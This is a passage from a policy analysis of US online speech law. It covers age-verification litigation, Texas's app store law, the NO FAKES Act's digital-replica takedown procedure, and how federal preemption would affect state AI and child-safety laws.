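Appeals courts have ruled more favorably for the states, on grounds that do not depend on obscenity. The Eleventh Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny to Florida's restrictions on accounts for children under 16 and found them likely constitutional, partly because older teenagers were unaffected and children could still view platforms without an account. The Sixth Circuit rejected a challenge to Ohio's parental consent law. One judge in the majority thought the law survived strict scrutiny, while the other thought the challengers had not shown enough about how it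 would apply in practice.

A constitutional challenge to KOSA's implied age-verification mandate would also have to contend with the bill's text, which disclaims any requirement to verify ages. The Texas, Florida and Ohio laws, by contrast, imposed explicit requirements on companies. The government could argue that platforms checked their users' ages by choice. A challenger would then have to show that no sensible company could comply with KOSA without checking ages, which is difficult because a company could instead change settings for everyone.

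### Texas's app store law

Texas's SB 2420 is the closest existing test of the App Store Accountability Act. The Texas law requires app stores to verify every user's age and to get a parent's consent before anyone under 18 downloads an app or makes a purchase in one. Developers must also rate their apps for four age groups, according to *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect* (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026). Utah and Louisiana have passed similar laws.

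The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, and Students Engaged in Advancing Texas, an advocacy group, sued separately over the Texas App Store Accountability Act in October 2025. In December Judge Robert Pitman blocked the law before it took effect. He applied strict scrutiny and wrote that the law restricted "access to a vast universe of speech", according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *Texas Federal Court Enjoins Texas App Store Accountability Act* (2025). He compared it to requiring every bookstore to check each customer's age at the door and to get a parent's permission before a child could enter and again before the child could buy a book.

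The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, disagreed. It allowed enforcement of the law in late May 2026 and gave its reasons on 4 June in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026). The court treated an app listing as, at most, speech that "proposes a commercial transaction", which gets only intermediate scrutiny. It included listings for free apps because users give their data in exchange. The judges added that the law might not regulate speech at all. They thought the law's age checks and consent rules were a reasonable fit with Texas's interest in protecting children's safety and privacy.

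The court's reasoning is strong on the contracts that come with apps. A 12-year-old who downloads a game may agree to let a company track her location and to give up her right to sue, and a state can reasonably want a parent to approve that. But the reasoning doesn't fully answer Pitman's comparison. Buying a novel is also a commercial transaction, and few judges would review a law requiring age checks at every bookstore as if it regulated only advertisements and sales. The Fifth Circuit replied that a product does not escape ordinary commercial rules just because it contains protected speech. That is true of a sales tax, but SB 2420 restricts who can get the product.

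The order has limited weight as a precedent because it decided only whether Texas could enforce the law during the appeal, and Judge Catharina Haynes joined the result but not the reasoning. ABC News' *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law* (2026) reports that on 6 July Justice Samuel Alito issued one-sentence orders denying both groups' requests to block the law. Such a denial is weak evidence of how the case will end, as Kavanaugh's statement in the Mississippi case shows. The trade group expected an expedited hearing at the Fifth Circuit in early August, with the law remaining in force until the court ruled.

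Texas's lawyers relied heavily on parental authority, arguing that without the law a child with a phone could download almost anything without a parent's knowledge. The students' lawyers replied that the choice of how to supervise a child belonged to each parent, not the government, ABC News reports. The law helps parents who want to approve their children's apps but have not managed to set up the controls on their phones, but it overrides parents who would let a 17-year-old choose her own newspapers.

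The Supreme Court has been sceptical of making parental consent the default for lawful speech. In *Brown*, the video game case, it doubted that a state could help parents by punishing others for conveying protected speech to children merely because some parents might disapprove, and noted that concerned parents could already use the industry's ratings. Loesel and the International Center for Law & Economics likewise argue that parents can use the controls now available on phones and apps. Supporters can fairly answer that many parents never turn those controls on, but Congress could require app stores to offer them during setup without requiring every adult to prove their age.

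Unlike Texas's SB 2420, the House text of the federal bill does not make developers rate their apps, so challengers would have less reason to argue that the government is forcing companies to speak. But its age checks and consent rules are close to Texas's, and a court that accepted Pitman's bookstore comparison would probably block them too.

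## A federal right in voice and likeness, and the removal of lawful speech

The NO FAKES Act protects adults as well as children, and it does not depend on knowing anyone's age. EFF accepts that digital replicas can do real harm to people's privacy. But it and other free speech groups expect that platforms will respond to complaints by removing satire, history and commentary along with the fakes.

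Blackburn and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the current version in May 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in June, as Donaldson (2026) notes in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*. On 30 September, Senator Ted Cruz blocked Blackburn's attempt to pass it on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

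The day before the committee vote, EFF and nine other groups sent a letter urging senators not to advance the bill in its current form. FIRE and R Street signed it, as did the ACLU, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and Fight for the Future, whose other statements in June were not about this bill.

### What the right covers

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), as the committee amended it, counts something as a digital replica only if the person never gave the performance shown, or if someone materially altered the fundamental character of a real one. A replica must also be computer-generated and highly realistic, so a human impressionist's act and a drawn cartoon do not qualify, although R Street lists political cartoons among the material that complaints could remove.

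Every individual, famous or not, would have the right. After a person's death, it would pass to the heirs for ten years. They could renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, by showing that they were still making authorised public use of the voice or likeness. The committee made renewal much easier for performers' estates by counting having an old film or album on sale as use.

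A living person could not sell the right, and the committee added that creditors could not take it in bankruptcy. The person could license it for up to ten years, in a signed agreement with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A minor's licence would need a court's approval, last at most five years and end when the minor turned 18. Union agreements that address digital replicas could set different terms.

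The groups' letter warned that a background actor who signs a release, or someone who clicks through a platform's terms of service, could lose control of their own face for years. The actor could realistically lose that control for ten years, but a vague line in the terms of service would probably fail the requirement for a specific description.

The bill would make people liable for making a replica available to the public if they know, or deliberately avoid knowing, that the right holder has not authorised it, but not for making one and keeping it private. An individual would owe $5,000 per work and most companies $25,000, or the victim's actual losses plus the violator's profits if that total was higher. Courts could add punitive damages for wilful violations. Labelling the replica as AI-generated would not be a defence.

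Toolmakers would be liable for a product that is primarily designed to make unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose. A separate clause protects the makers of general-purpose tools from liability for what users publish. The Cato Institute misreads these provisions when it says it would become illegal to build a tool merely capable of making a replica. It imagines a person in an old photograph shutting down an app that animates photos, but such an app is not designed around specific people.

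The bill excludes several uses of a replica:

- news, public affairs and sports reports, if the replica is their subject or materially relevant to it
- documentary, historical and biographical works, even if partly fictionalised, unless the replica creates a false impression that the person really took part
- commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, if the use is "consistent with the public interest" in bona fide work of that kind
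- fleeting or negligible uses
- advertisements for works that qualify under the other exclusions

None of these exclusions applies to sexually explicit replicas. Non-profit libraries and accredited non-profit schools have separate exemptions, which address one of the critics' best-known examples. FIRE's *The NO FAKES Act is a real threat to free expression*, which discusses the 2025 version, opens with a fourth-grade teacher who faces thousands of dollars in damages for showing pupils an AI-generated Ronald Reagan. Under the current text, a teacher at an accredited non-profit school would not be liable if the lesson had no commercial purpose.

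### One complaint from notice to restoration

Suppose a comedian posts a video in which a realistic copy of a governor boasts about breaking his promises, and the governor's lawyer complains to the platform.

1. The lawyer sends a signed notice that identifies the video and states a good-faith belief that it is an unauthorised replica and that no exclusion applies. The only statement the lawyer makes under penalty of perjury is that he has authority to act for the governor.
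2. The platform removes the video "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible". The bill sets no deadline in hours or days.
3. If the platform exists mainly to host users' uploads, it also removes any later upload that matches the video's digital fingerprint, an identifier computed from the file.
4. The platform tells the comedian and the governor what it has done.
5. The comedian can send a counter-notice explaining why the video is lawful. He must make this statement under penalty of perjury, sign it in front of a notary, give his name and address, and agree that a federal court can hear a case against him.
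6. The platform may then restore the video, but it does not have to. If it chooses to, it passes the counter-notice to the governor's side and waits at least 14 days. If the governor sues, the video has to come down.

The comedian risks perjury in stating that the video is lawful, while the governor's lawyer risks it only in stating whom he represents. The timing also favours the governor, because if the lawyer complains ten days before an election, the platform cannot restore the video before the vote without losing its protection from liability.

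Critics have exaggerated the bill's duty to keep copies off platforms. EFF wrote in June that platforms would need filters to find "anything that might be a digital replica", and the Cato Institute describes a search for all other content containing the replica. The bill requires a match so precise that misidentification is effectively impossible, covers only files uploaded after the platform processes the notice, and disclaims any other duty to monitor. But a digital fingerprint cannot distinguish between uses of the same file, so if a consumer group reposted a fraudulent advertisement to warn people about it, the platform's software might remove the warning too.

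The governor could also find out who the comedian is without waiting for a counter-notice. A right holder can ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering the platform to identify whoever posted a replica. The request must include a copy of the notice and a sworn statement that its purpose is to enforce the right. The Cato Institute objects that no judge would first weigh the evidence or the speaker's interest in anonymity, as courts often do in other civil cases. This is a serious flaw, because a politician could use the procedure to unmask a critic whose video was plainly satire. The platform could still ask a judge to cancel the subpoena, but it might not make the effort.

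### Copyright law and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The procedure comes largely from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the 1998 law under which platforms remove material after a copyright complaint. Earlier drafts of the NO FAKES Act had no counter-notice process, according to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The current bill has one, but it is weaker than the DMCA's because it lets the platform decide whether to restore the material. Under the DMCA, a platform that wants protection from its user's claims over a removal must restore the material within 14 business days of a valid counter-notice, unless the complainant sues.

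According to the Congressional Research Service, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent when the person depicted asks them to. The law covers both real and AI-generated images.

| | Copyright (DMCA) | TAKE IT DOWN Act | NO FAKES Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Infringing copies | Intimate images published without consent | Unauthorised digital replicas of any kind |
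| Time to remove | "Expeditiously" | 48 hours | As soon as feasible |
| Other copies | No general duty to look for them | Reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies | Later uploads that match the fingerprint |
| Restoring a lawful post | Generally within 14 business days, unless the complainant sues | No procedure | At the platform's choice, after at least 14 days |
| False complaints | Damages for knowing misrepresentation, with no minimum | No specific penalty | At least $25,000 per notice |

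Platforms had to comply with the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty from 19 May 2026. That is too recent for a settled record, and the act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or how many prove mistaken. Even a good record would be weak evidence of how well removal would work under the NO FAKES Act, because it can take a lawsuit to decide whether a video is bona fide satire, while a moderator can usually see whether an image is intimate.

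### Why a platform might remove a lawful video

A speaker can rely on the exclusions in court, but the platform decides whether the video stays up in the meantime. The bill would remove the platform's usual protection by classifying the new right as intellectual property. Section 230, the 1996 law that shields platforms from most liability for what users post, does not cover intellectual property claims. The platform would then risk liability if it kept the video up after a valid notice, and it could avoid that risk by removing the video. Loesel predicts that platforms would "delete first and ask questions later".

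Suppose a platform's reviewers are 98% sure that the governor video is lawful, and the video will earn $10 in advertising. If the governor were certain to sue, the expected damages would be 2% of $25,000, or $500, so the platform would lose money by keeping the video. Most complainants would not sue. If only one in a hundred did, the expected damages would fall to $5, but the platform would still lose money if defending a lawsuit cost $100,000, because that would add an expected $1,000. The platform would rarely recover its legal fees, because a successful defendant gets them only if the complainant sued in bad faith, while a successful complainant always recovers them.

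These figures are invented, except for the $25,000, but they suggest that legal costs would matter more than the large penalties critics usually cite. EFF says a platform that misjudges satire faces up to $750,000 per work. That maximum applies to platforms that have not made a good-faith effort to follow the takedown rules. A platform that has a working system but misjudges one video would more likely owe $25,000, although a complainant might argue that refusing to remove the video showed bad faith. The Cato Institute repeats a technology trade group's calculation that roughly 1,300 uploads could cost a service more than $1 billion, but at the lower rate they would cost about $33 million.

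EFF is right about a more important gap. A platform that reasonably but wrongly believes something is not a digital replica owes only actual damages. That limit does not apply when the platform reasonably but wrongly believes a replica is excluded as satire, news or commentary, even though those are the judgments that protect lawful speech. Congress could fix much of the problem by extending the limit to the exclusions.

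### Four videos under the bill

The governor video is probably lawful, since a court would very likely treat it as satire or criticism, but the governor could argue over the words "bona fide" and "consistent with the public interest". The Cato Institute reports that Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat and co-sponsor, told the committee the bill was needed to stop an AI-generated advertisement attacking Representative Becca Balint, because it "was not satire". An attack on a politician can still be criticism without being satire. If a senator who helped write the bill overlooks this, a moderator with two minutes per complaint probably will too.

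A documentary re-creation is riskier because the exclusion depends on whether viewers would think the recording was real. The 2021 film *Roadrunner* used software to make the late chef Anthony Bourdain seem to read aloud an email he had written, without telling viewers. His estate could probably have sued under this bill even though the words were his. FIRE argues that the condition about what viewers would think nullifies the exclusion, since film-makers generally want re-creations to be convincing. That overstates the problem, because although a label on screen is not a defence in itself under the bill, a film-maker could still use one as evidence that nobody was misled.

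The exclusions cover parody, such as a fan cloning a country singer's voice to mock the singer's lyrics. But none clearly applies if the fan has the voice sing a birthday greeting to a friend and posts it publicly. Both the singer and the singer's record company could complain, and the fan could owe $5,000. The Cato Institute objects that the exclusions are a closed list, while the First Amendment also protects harmless jokes and experiments that fit no category. The fan could still raise the First Amendment in court, and the counter-notice form allows for other valid legal defences, but few fans would hire a lawyer and visit a notary to defend a post like this.

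The bill works best against a fake advertisement in which a famous actor recommends a worthless diet pill. The law already forbids the fraud, but the seller may be abroad and untraceable, so the actor needs the advertisement removed quickly. Swindlers are unlikely to swear before a notary that their advertisement is genuine. But they could evade the fingerprint by editing the video slightly, and the actor would then have to complain again.

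### Evidence on mistaken takedowns

Most of the evidence on false complaints comes from copyright, and much of it is old. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined takedown requests from 2013, nearly all of them sent to Google's search engine. They found that almost a third were of questionable validity, including about 4% that plainly targeted the wrong material. The Cato Institute says studies have put the share of false or improper reports anywhere from 5% to 70%. A range that wide suggests the studies counted different things, and none of these figures measures how many lawful posts platforms removed.

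The Cato Institute also cites Google's data on Europe's "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask search engines to hide results about them, and says about half of the requests are improper. If those are the requests Google turned down, the figure also shows that a large company will examine complaints and refuse many of them. A small forum without a legal department is much more likely to remove whatever people complain about.

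The timing of a takedown can hurt a speaker. In September 2023 the public access television station in Waltham, Massachusetts, sent YouTube three copyright notices about 15 videos by Channel 781, a group of volunteer journalists who had posted excerpts from city government meetings. YouTube removed the videos and temporarily disabled the group's account days before a local election. Channel 781 sued the station for misrepresentation and lost, according to EFF's *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case*. EFF represented the group and planned to appeal.

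The NO FAKES Act would punish false notices more severely. A complainant who failed to consider the exclusions in good faith would be treated as having lied knowingly, and would owe at least $25,000 per notice. Three such notices would cost at least $75,000, which should deter a local television station. EFF thinks the penalties "lack the teeth required to deter a malicious actor", which is probably true for some complainants. A billionaire could afford to pay, and other complainants are hard to identify. An interviewee in Press Gazette's *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* said that sites such as Sahara Reporters, which covers Nigeria, could not work out who had filed copyright complaints against them. The penalties also would not apply to someone who considered the exclusions and honestly reached the wrong conclusion.

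The same penalty applies to false counter-notices, so a speaker who is unsure of the law also takes a risk by filing one. Copyright law already allows claims over false counter-notices. Goldman's *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices?* describes a court that let such a claim proceed because the threat of restoration could be enough harm, even if YouTube had never restored the videos.

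### The case for the bill

Supporters point out that a convincing fake can ruin someone who isn't famous and can't afford to sue. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, gives the example of a fake recording of a Baltimore school principal. In the 2024 recording, he appeared to make racist and antisemitic remarks, and he received threats. The TAKE IT DOWN Act would not have helped him, because the recording was not intimate. He might have won a defamation suit eventually, but a takedown could have limited the damage within hours.

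Performers also have an economic reason to support the bill, since a studio or advertiser that can generate an actor's voice may not need to hire the actor. SAG-AFTRA, the union for screen actors and broadcasters, gathered 16,000 signatures for an open letter supporting the bill, according to Gadget Review's *16,000 SAG-AFTRA Members Demand Congress Crack Down on AI Fakes*. Record companies face similar competition from cloned singers. Their trade association, the RIAA, argues in *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* that the bill fits the White House's March framework, and quotes the framework's warning that nobody should be able to abuse such a law "to stifle free speech online". The optional restoration and the clerk's subpoena are hard to reconcile with that warning.

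Several companies that would have to obey the NO FAKES Act support it. RIAA (2026) lists OpenAI, Google and YouTube, IBM and Spotify among the bill's endorsers. *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act Toward Passage* (Hollabaugh, 2026) reports supporters' arguments that the bill would set one national rule, displacing some state likeness laws, and that platforms would face no liability after a prompt removal. This support is good evidence that large platforms find the takedown system acceptable, but only weak evidence that users' speech would be safe, because companies benefit from a rule that protects them whenever they delete a post.

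The broadcasters' support is more telling because they employ many journalists, and FIRE had warned that politicians would sue journalists for showing newsworthy deepfakes. The broadcasters were apparently content with the bill's wording. Their letter to Congress, quoted in TV Technology's *Broadcasters Back NO FAKES Act*, praised its "important exclusions" for news reporting and commentary. But broadcasters also have lawyers and their own channels, whereas a group like Channel 781 has neither and depends on YouTube.

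### The right of publicity and the First Amendment

Most states already recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control commercial uses of their name or likeness. FIRE notes that the right has traditionally covered advertising and merchandise, and objects that the bill would extend it to expression in general. The Supreme Court has ruled on this right only once, in *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977). An Ohio television station had shown Hugo Zacchini's entire 15-second human cannonball act on the news without his permission. The Court held by five votes to four that the First Amendment did not protect the station from having to pay him.

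*Zacchini* gives the bill's supporters a good argument against substitutes for a performer's work. The Court compared the right to copyright and reasoned that people who could see the whole act on television had less reason to buy a ticket. An album made with a clone of a singer's voice could similarly take sales from the real singer. The ruling helps supporters less with the governor video, which competes with nothing the governor sells. Zacchini also wanted payment for a broadcast, whereas the NO FAKES Act would let people have speech removed before any court had ruled on it.

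In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the preacher Jerry Falwell sued over a parody advertisement in which he appeared to describe a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the magazine. It held that a public figure could not recover damages for emotional distress caused by such a parody without showing that it contained a false statement of fact, and that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The Court also refused to let jurors punish speech for being "outrageous", because they might then rely on their own tastes.

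The phrase "consistent with the public interest" raises the same problem, since jurors who admire the governor may see no public interest in mocking him. The NO FAKES Act also does not require a complainant to prove that anyone was deceived, so *Hustler* would be a strong defence for an obviously absurd video. It would be a much weaker defence for a realistic fake that its maker meant viewers to believe, because such a video could be a knowingly false statement of fact.

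Courts would probably uphold the right against fraudulent advertisements and cloned albums, but refuse to enforce it against political satire that nobody could mistake for fact. A comedian whose satire was removed would very likely win in court, but only if he could afford to bring or defend a case, and the platform could still decline to restore his video.

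## What blocking state AI laws would mean, and why free speech groups divide on it

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, passed in 2024, protects people's voices and likenesses from imitation by AI. If Congress passed the NO FAKES Act together with preemption, the Tennessee law might survive in whole, in part or not at all, depending on a clause the negotiators had not published. Free speech groups disagree about whether losing state AI laws would be good, partly because the laws do such different things.

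### Forms of preemption

Suppose a federal law bars social media platforms from sending notifications to minors between midnight and 6 a.m. One state's ban starts at 10 p.m. Another state requires platforms to deliver friends' messages to minors, with an alert, at any hour. A third has no rule on notifications but requires AI chatbots to remind minors to take breaks.

If the federal law is a floor, it sets a minimum that states can add to. The 10 p.m. rule and the chatbot rule survive, but the rule requiring alerts at any hour does not. *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety* (Thayer, 2026) compares this to the federal minimum wage, which states may exceed.

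Conflict preemption removes only state laws that clash with the federal one. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts find a clash when a company cannot physically obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. The 10 p.m. rule would probably survive, because a platform can obey both laws by going quiet at 10 p.m. But the outcome is hard to predict, because a company could argue that Congress chose midnight to balance sleep and communication, and that the state rule upsets that balance.

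Under field preemption, Congress takes over a whole area of regulation, as it largely has with airline safety. If Congress took over children's online safety this way, it would block all three state laws, including the chatbot rule, even though no federal rule on chatbots would replace it.

Blackburn's spokesperson said the package would only stop states from legislating on the "same subject matter". Her office calls this subject-matter preemption, which is not one of the standard categories. Read literally, it amounts to field preemption over a few narrow fields. It would block the 10 p.m. rule, even though a platform could easily obey it, because it and the federal law both concern notifications to minors. The chatbot rule would stand if the subject were defined as notifications, but not if it were defined as children's safety online.

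Thayer, who runs the Digital Progress Institute, a technology policy group, took public reports of the deal to mean conflict preemption, which he considers the most promising option. The spokesperson's words don't fit that reading, because a ban on legislating about a subject also removes state laws that don't conflict with federal law. But he could still be right about the final text, since Blackburn's March draft would have preempted only state laws that conflicted with it, and her staff might have reused that clause.

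### The KIDS Act's clause

The House rewrote the preemption clause of its children's safety bill in 2026. The March draft (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) barred states from requiring pornography sites to verify ages at all, because the federal requirement would replace theirs. It left in place state contract, tort and product liability law, criminal law and general consumer protection law. Most of the bill's other parts preempted state laws that conflicted with them.

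Trial lawyers thought the exceptions were worthless. The American Association for Justice's *Oppose H.R. 7757* (2026) said that the draft disclaimed any duty of care, which a negligence suit requires. It concluded that a company could treat state negligence law as conflicting with the bill, leaving no tort law for the exception to save. This reads too much into the draft, which said only that one of its own provisions did not impose a duty of care. Declining to create a federal duty does not forbid states from recognising one, though companies would probably have argued that it did.

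In May, the attorneys general of 42 states, the District of Columbia and the Northern Mariana Islands opposed the bill in a joint letter, calling its preemption "sweeping" and saying it was too soon to stop states from experimenting (state attorneys general, 2026). They also said many of them strongly supported the Senate version of KOSA, partly because it let states pass similar protections of their own. Subject-matter preemption would stop states from doing that, so their support for KOSA does not show that they would support the package.

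The 22 June text of the *Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) replaced the ban on state age checks with a clause that preempts a state law "only to the extent" that it conflicts with the bill, and lets states give minors "greater protection". The part on AI chatbots has the same clause. Democrats had objected to the March wording, and The Washington Times (2026) noted that the change would benefit Republican and Democratic states that already had their own laws, such as Utah, Texas, New York and California.

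Some senators were not satisfied. Cantwell said the House wording would have prevented the landmark California suits against social media companies, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee, replied that the wording's explicit purpose was to let states pass stronger laws, including laws with a duty of care. Pallone has the better argument, because the Congressional Research Service reads the House-passed bill as expressly preserving more protective state laws and state tort and product liability law.

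The revision does little for people who think states already restrict too much speech, because a federal floor leaves the strictest state laws in force and removes only those that protect minors less than Congress chose. The wording also leaves room for dispute about what protects a minor. If a state barred platforms from hiding support groups for gay teenagers, its lawyers would argue that the law increases protection, but a hostile federal official might disagree and claim that it reduces protection.

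### State laws the package might displace

Four state laws show how much depends on the wording:

- California's SB 243, signed in 2025, covers companion chatbots, which are AI systems designed to keep up a relationship with the user. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might be misled, and must have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. For users they know to be minors, they must also give break reminders every three hours and limit sexual content.
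- California's SB 53, also from 2025, covers the developers of the most powerful AI models, often called frontier models. The largest must publish their safety plans, and developers must report serious safety incidents to the state.
- Tennessee's ELVIS Act lets people sue over unauthorised use of their voice or likeness, and over tools whose main purpose is to imitate a particular person.
- Texas's SB 2420 requires app stores to verify ages and obtain parents' consent.

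The table assumes the package contained only KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and the App Store Accountability Act. Each answer is conditional because no preemption clause had been published.

| State law | Federal floor | Conflict preemption | "Same subject matter" | Field preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (companion chatbots) | Survives | Probably survives | Survives if the subject is social media design; falls if it is children's online safety | Falls if the field is AI or children's online safety |
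| SB 53 (frontier models) | Survives | Survives | Very probably survives | Falls if the field is AI |
| ELVIS Act (voice and likeness) | Survives where it protects people more | Mostly survives | Probably falls for digital replicas, unless exempted | Falls if the field is digital replicas |
| SB 2420 (app stores) | Survives where it is stricter | Mostly survives | Almost certainly falls | Falls if the field is children's online safety |

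SB 243 is the hardest to classify. KOSA covers social media, games, messaging and video streaming, and a stand-alone chatbot is not obviously any of these. But KOSA and SB 243 both deal with suicidal behaviour among minors, so a company could argue that they share a subject. Adding the GUARD Act, which is about companion chatbots, would remove most of the doubt. The broader proposal that the Daily Signal's sources described would too, because it expressly covered state versions of the GUARD Act.

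A separate exemption might protect the ELVIS Act. The 2025 version of the NO FAKES Act spared state digital replica laws that existed by 2 January 2025. If the package kept that exemption, Tennessee's law would survive, but states could no longer pass similar ones. Blackburn represents Tennessee and its music industry, so she had an obvious reason to keep the exemption.

Under the spokesperson's description, Texas would lose its app store law, but Texans would notice little change because a federal law would impose much the same age checks. The change would be greater for people in states that have no such law now. Preemption would not help critics of age verification in this case, because it would replace a rule in a few states with a similar rule in all of them.

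SB 53 would very probably be untouched, even though the administration had concentrated on stopping laws of this kind. According to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*, White House intervention gutted a frontier model bill in Tennessee, while states with companion chatbot bills were able to proceed. Biometric Update reported that the March framework likewise said states should keep their power to protect children and prevent fraud. The package as described would therefore remove some state laws the White House had been willing to tolerate and leave in place the ones it most wanted to stop.

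A different bill, the FRONTIER Act, is more likely to affect SB 53. Obernolte and Trahan followed their June draft with this bill, which would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Trahan called in a 19 November summary for a federal minimum that would leave more protective state laws in place.

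### Groups that want to keep state AI laws

EFF's statements in June left its view of preemption unclear, but an undated letter it wrote to Congress is more explicit. EFF wrote the letter when legislators were considering adding preemption to the annual defence bill, and said it would have the same concerns about a separate bill or an executive order. It urged Congress to oppose "federal preemption of stronger state AI laws" in the defence bill or any future legislation. This objection very probably covers Blackburn's package, at least where the package would remove state laws that are more protective than the federal ones.

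The letter gives two reasons. A moratorium would ignore ordinary people's worries about the harms that states have passed laws to address, and it would favour "a few, deep-pocketed companies looking to set their own rules". Demand Progress (2026), which works with some of the same groups, made a similar argument about the March version of the KIDS Act, calling it a bill "to protect AI companies when they harm kids".

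The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, has opposed each federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since December 2025. Much of its case is about who has the power to do so. Its president, Alan Butler, argued that President Trump could not ban state AI regulation by executive order, and in July EPIC told the FTC that the agency lacked the authority too. These arguments are strong against a president or an agency acting alone, but they would not help against Blackburn's package, because Congress can displace state law by statute. EPIC's other complaint, that the White House framework promoted dangerous AI and offered little protection, would still apply.

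EFF and EPIC can oppose preemption without approving of every state AI law. EFF opposes age verification, so it would not want to keep Texas's app store law for its own sake. Its position makes sense if it expects to defeat the state laws it opposes in court, one at a time, and expects a federal ban to be very hard to reverse.

### Groups that favour some preemption

The free-market groups' first argument is that complying with many different laws is costly. Loesel described state AI rules as "onerous or duplicative" and said American companies needed to be freed from a thicket of them. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the president told them not to. Thayer counts hundreds of children's online safety bills across 27 states in the first half of the year, though most bills never become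 law.

After the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws failed, R Street's Adam Thierer argued that the defeat hurt small AI firms most because only large companies could afford to comply with confusing and expensive state rules. FIRE's *So to Speak podcast transcript*, from July 2025, relays his argument, which contradicts EFF's claim that preemption serves a few rich companies.

Both claims are true of some laws. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so preempting it would mainly help the richest companies. SB 243 has no such threshold, so a three-person start-up with a companion chatbot must follow the same rules as Meta. Large companies also differ on preemption. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, has argued that courts should read preemption narrowly and resolve doubts in favour of the states, according to a June article published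 by the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group.

TechFreedom also gives a free speech reason for blocking state AI laws. Its lawyer Corbin Barthold said on the FIRE podcast that ten years was far too long for a moratorium, but he thought the basic idea was right because states should not control what AI models say or how companies train them. He expected Democratic states to require models to produce more equitable answers and Republican states to respond with equally bad requirements. Ari Cohn, who had moved from TechFreedom to FIRE, said that a company that cannot afford 50 versions of its model would build one to satisfy the strictest state, so California or New York would decide what a chatbot told people in Ohio.

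This is a good argument for a single national rule on what chatbots may say, but only if the rule is mild. A bad federal rule would apply in every state, so a company could not avoid it by leaving one. Cohn recognised this problem and said he probably would not trust the current Congress to write sensible AI regulation. The two camps disagree partly about whether Congress or 50 legislatures would do more damage to speech. KOSA and the NO FAKES Act give the free-market groups evidence of what Congress would write, and the groups dislike both bills.

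Preemption would also be quicker than suing. Andy Jung of TechFreedom wrote in the Washington Legal Foundation article that a lawsuit can challenge only one state law at a time, and that the challenger has to show the law is unconstitutional. Congress could remove many laws at once, including constitutional ones that are merely expensive. That breadth appeals to critics of state regulation and is why EFF objects.

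### FIRE's position

FIRE has argued that many kinds of state AI law violate the First Amendment. *Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Speech* (Coleman, 2026), presented to Kentucky legislators in January, lists the kinds FIRE considers riskiest: laws that restrict who may use an AI system or what lawful things a chatbot may say, forbid people to use AI to create protected expression, make users prove their identity, or require government-written labels and warnings. Coleman cited a federal court's decision to strike down a California law on election deepfakes. He also asked Kentucky to narrow its 2025 AI law because its disclosure and assessment rules might compel speech.

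Coleman wanted states to start with their existing laws against fraud, defamation, discrimination and unfair business practices. If those left a gap, he preferred amending them narrowly over passing a broad new AI law. He did not ask Congress to preempt anything. Someone who argues that a law is unconstitutional is asking legislators not to pass it or judges to strike it down, and neither requires a federal statute.

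FIRE's other statements neither endorse nor reject preemption. In the July 2025 podcast, host Nico Perrino said he did not know whether FIRE had a position on the moratorium, or what it was. He personally admired Section 230, which overrides conflicting state laws and which he credits with more or less creating the internet. Cohn was less enthusiastic about preemption, but denied being entirely sceptical. These were two employees talking on a podcast, and a year later FIRE's reported comment on Blackburn's package addressed only the bills.

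### The two positions applied to particular laws

SB 243 regulates what chatbots say, so it raises the speech problem directly. Its required disclosures and break reminders are government-mandated messages of the kind on Coleman's list. A company worried about the rule on suicide might also make its chatbot refuse to discuss *Hamlet* with a student. But the law lets users sue if an operator's violation injures them, and the package as described in June would give them nothing comparable.

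The First Amendment may not protect a companion chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead. The mother's 14-year-old son had killed himself after becoming attached to one of the company's characters. The company argued that its chatbot's output was protected expression, but the judge was not prepared to hold at that stage that it was speech. The mother sued for negligence and wrongful death, so she did not need a special AI law.

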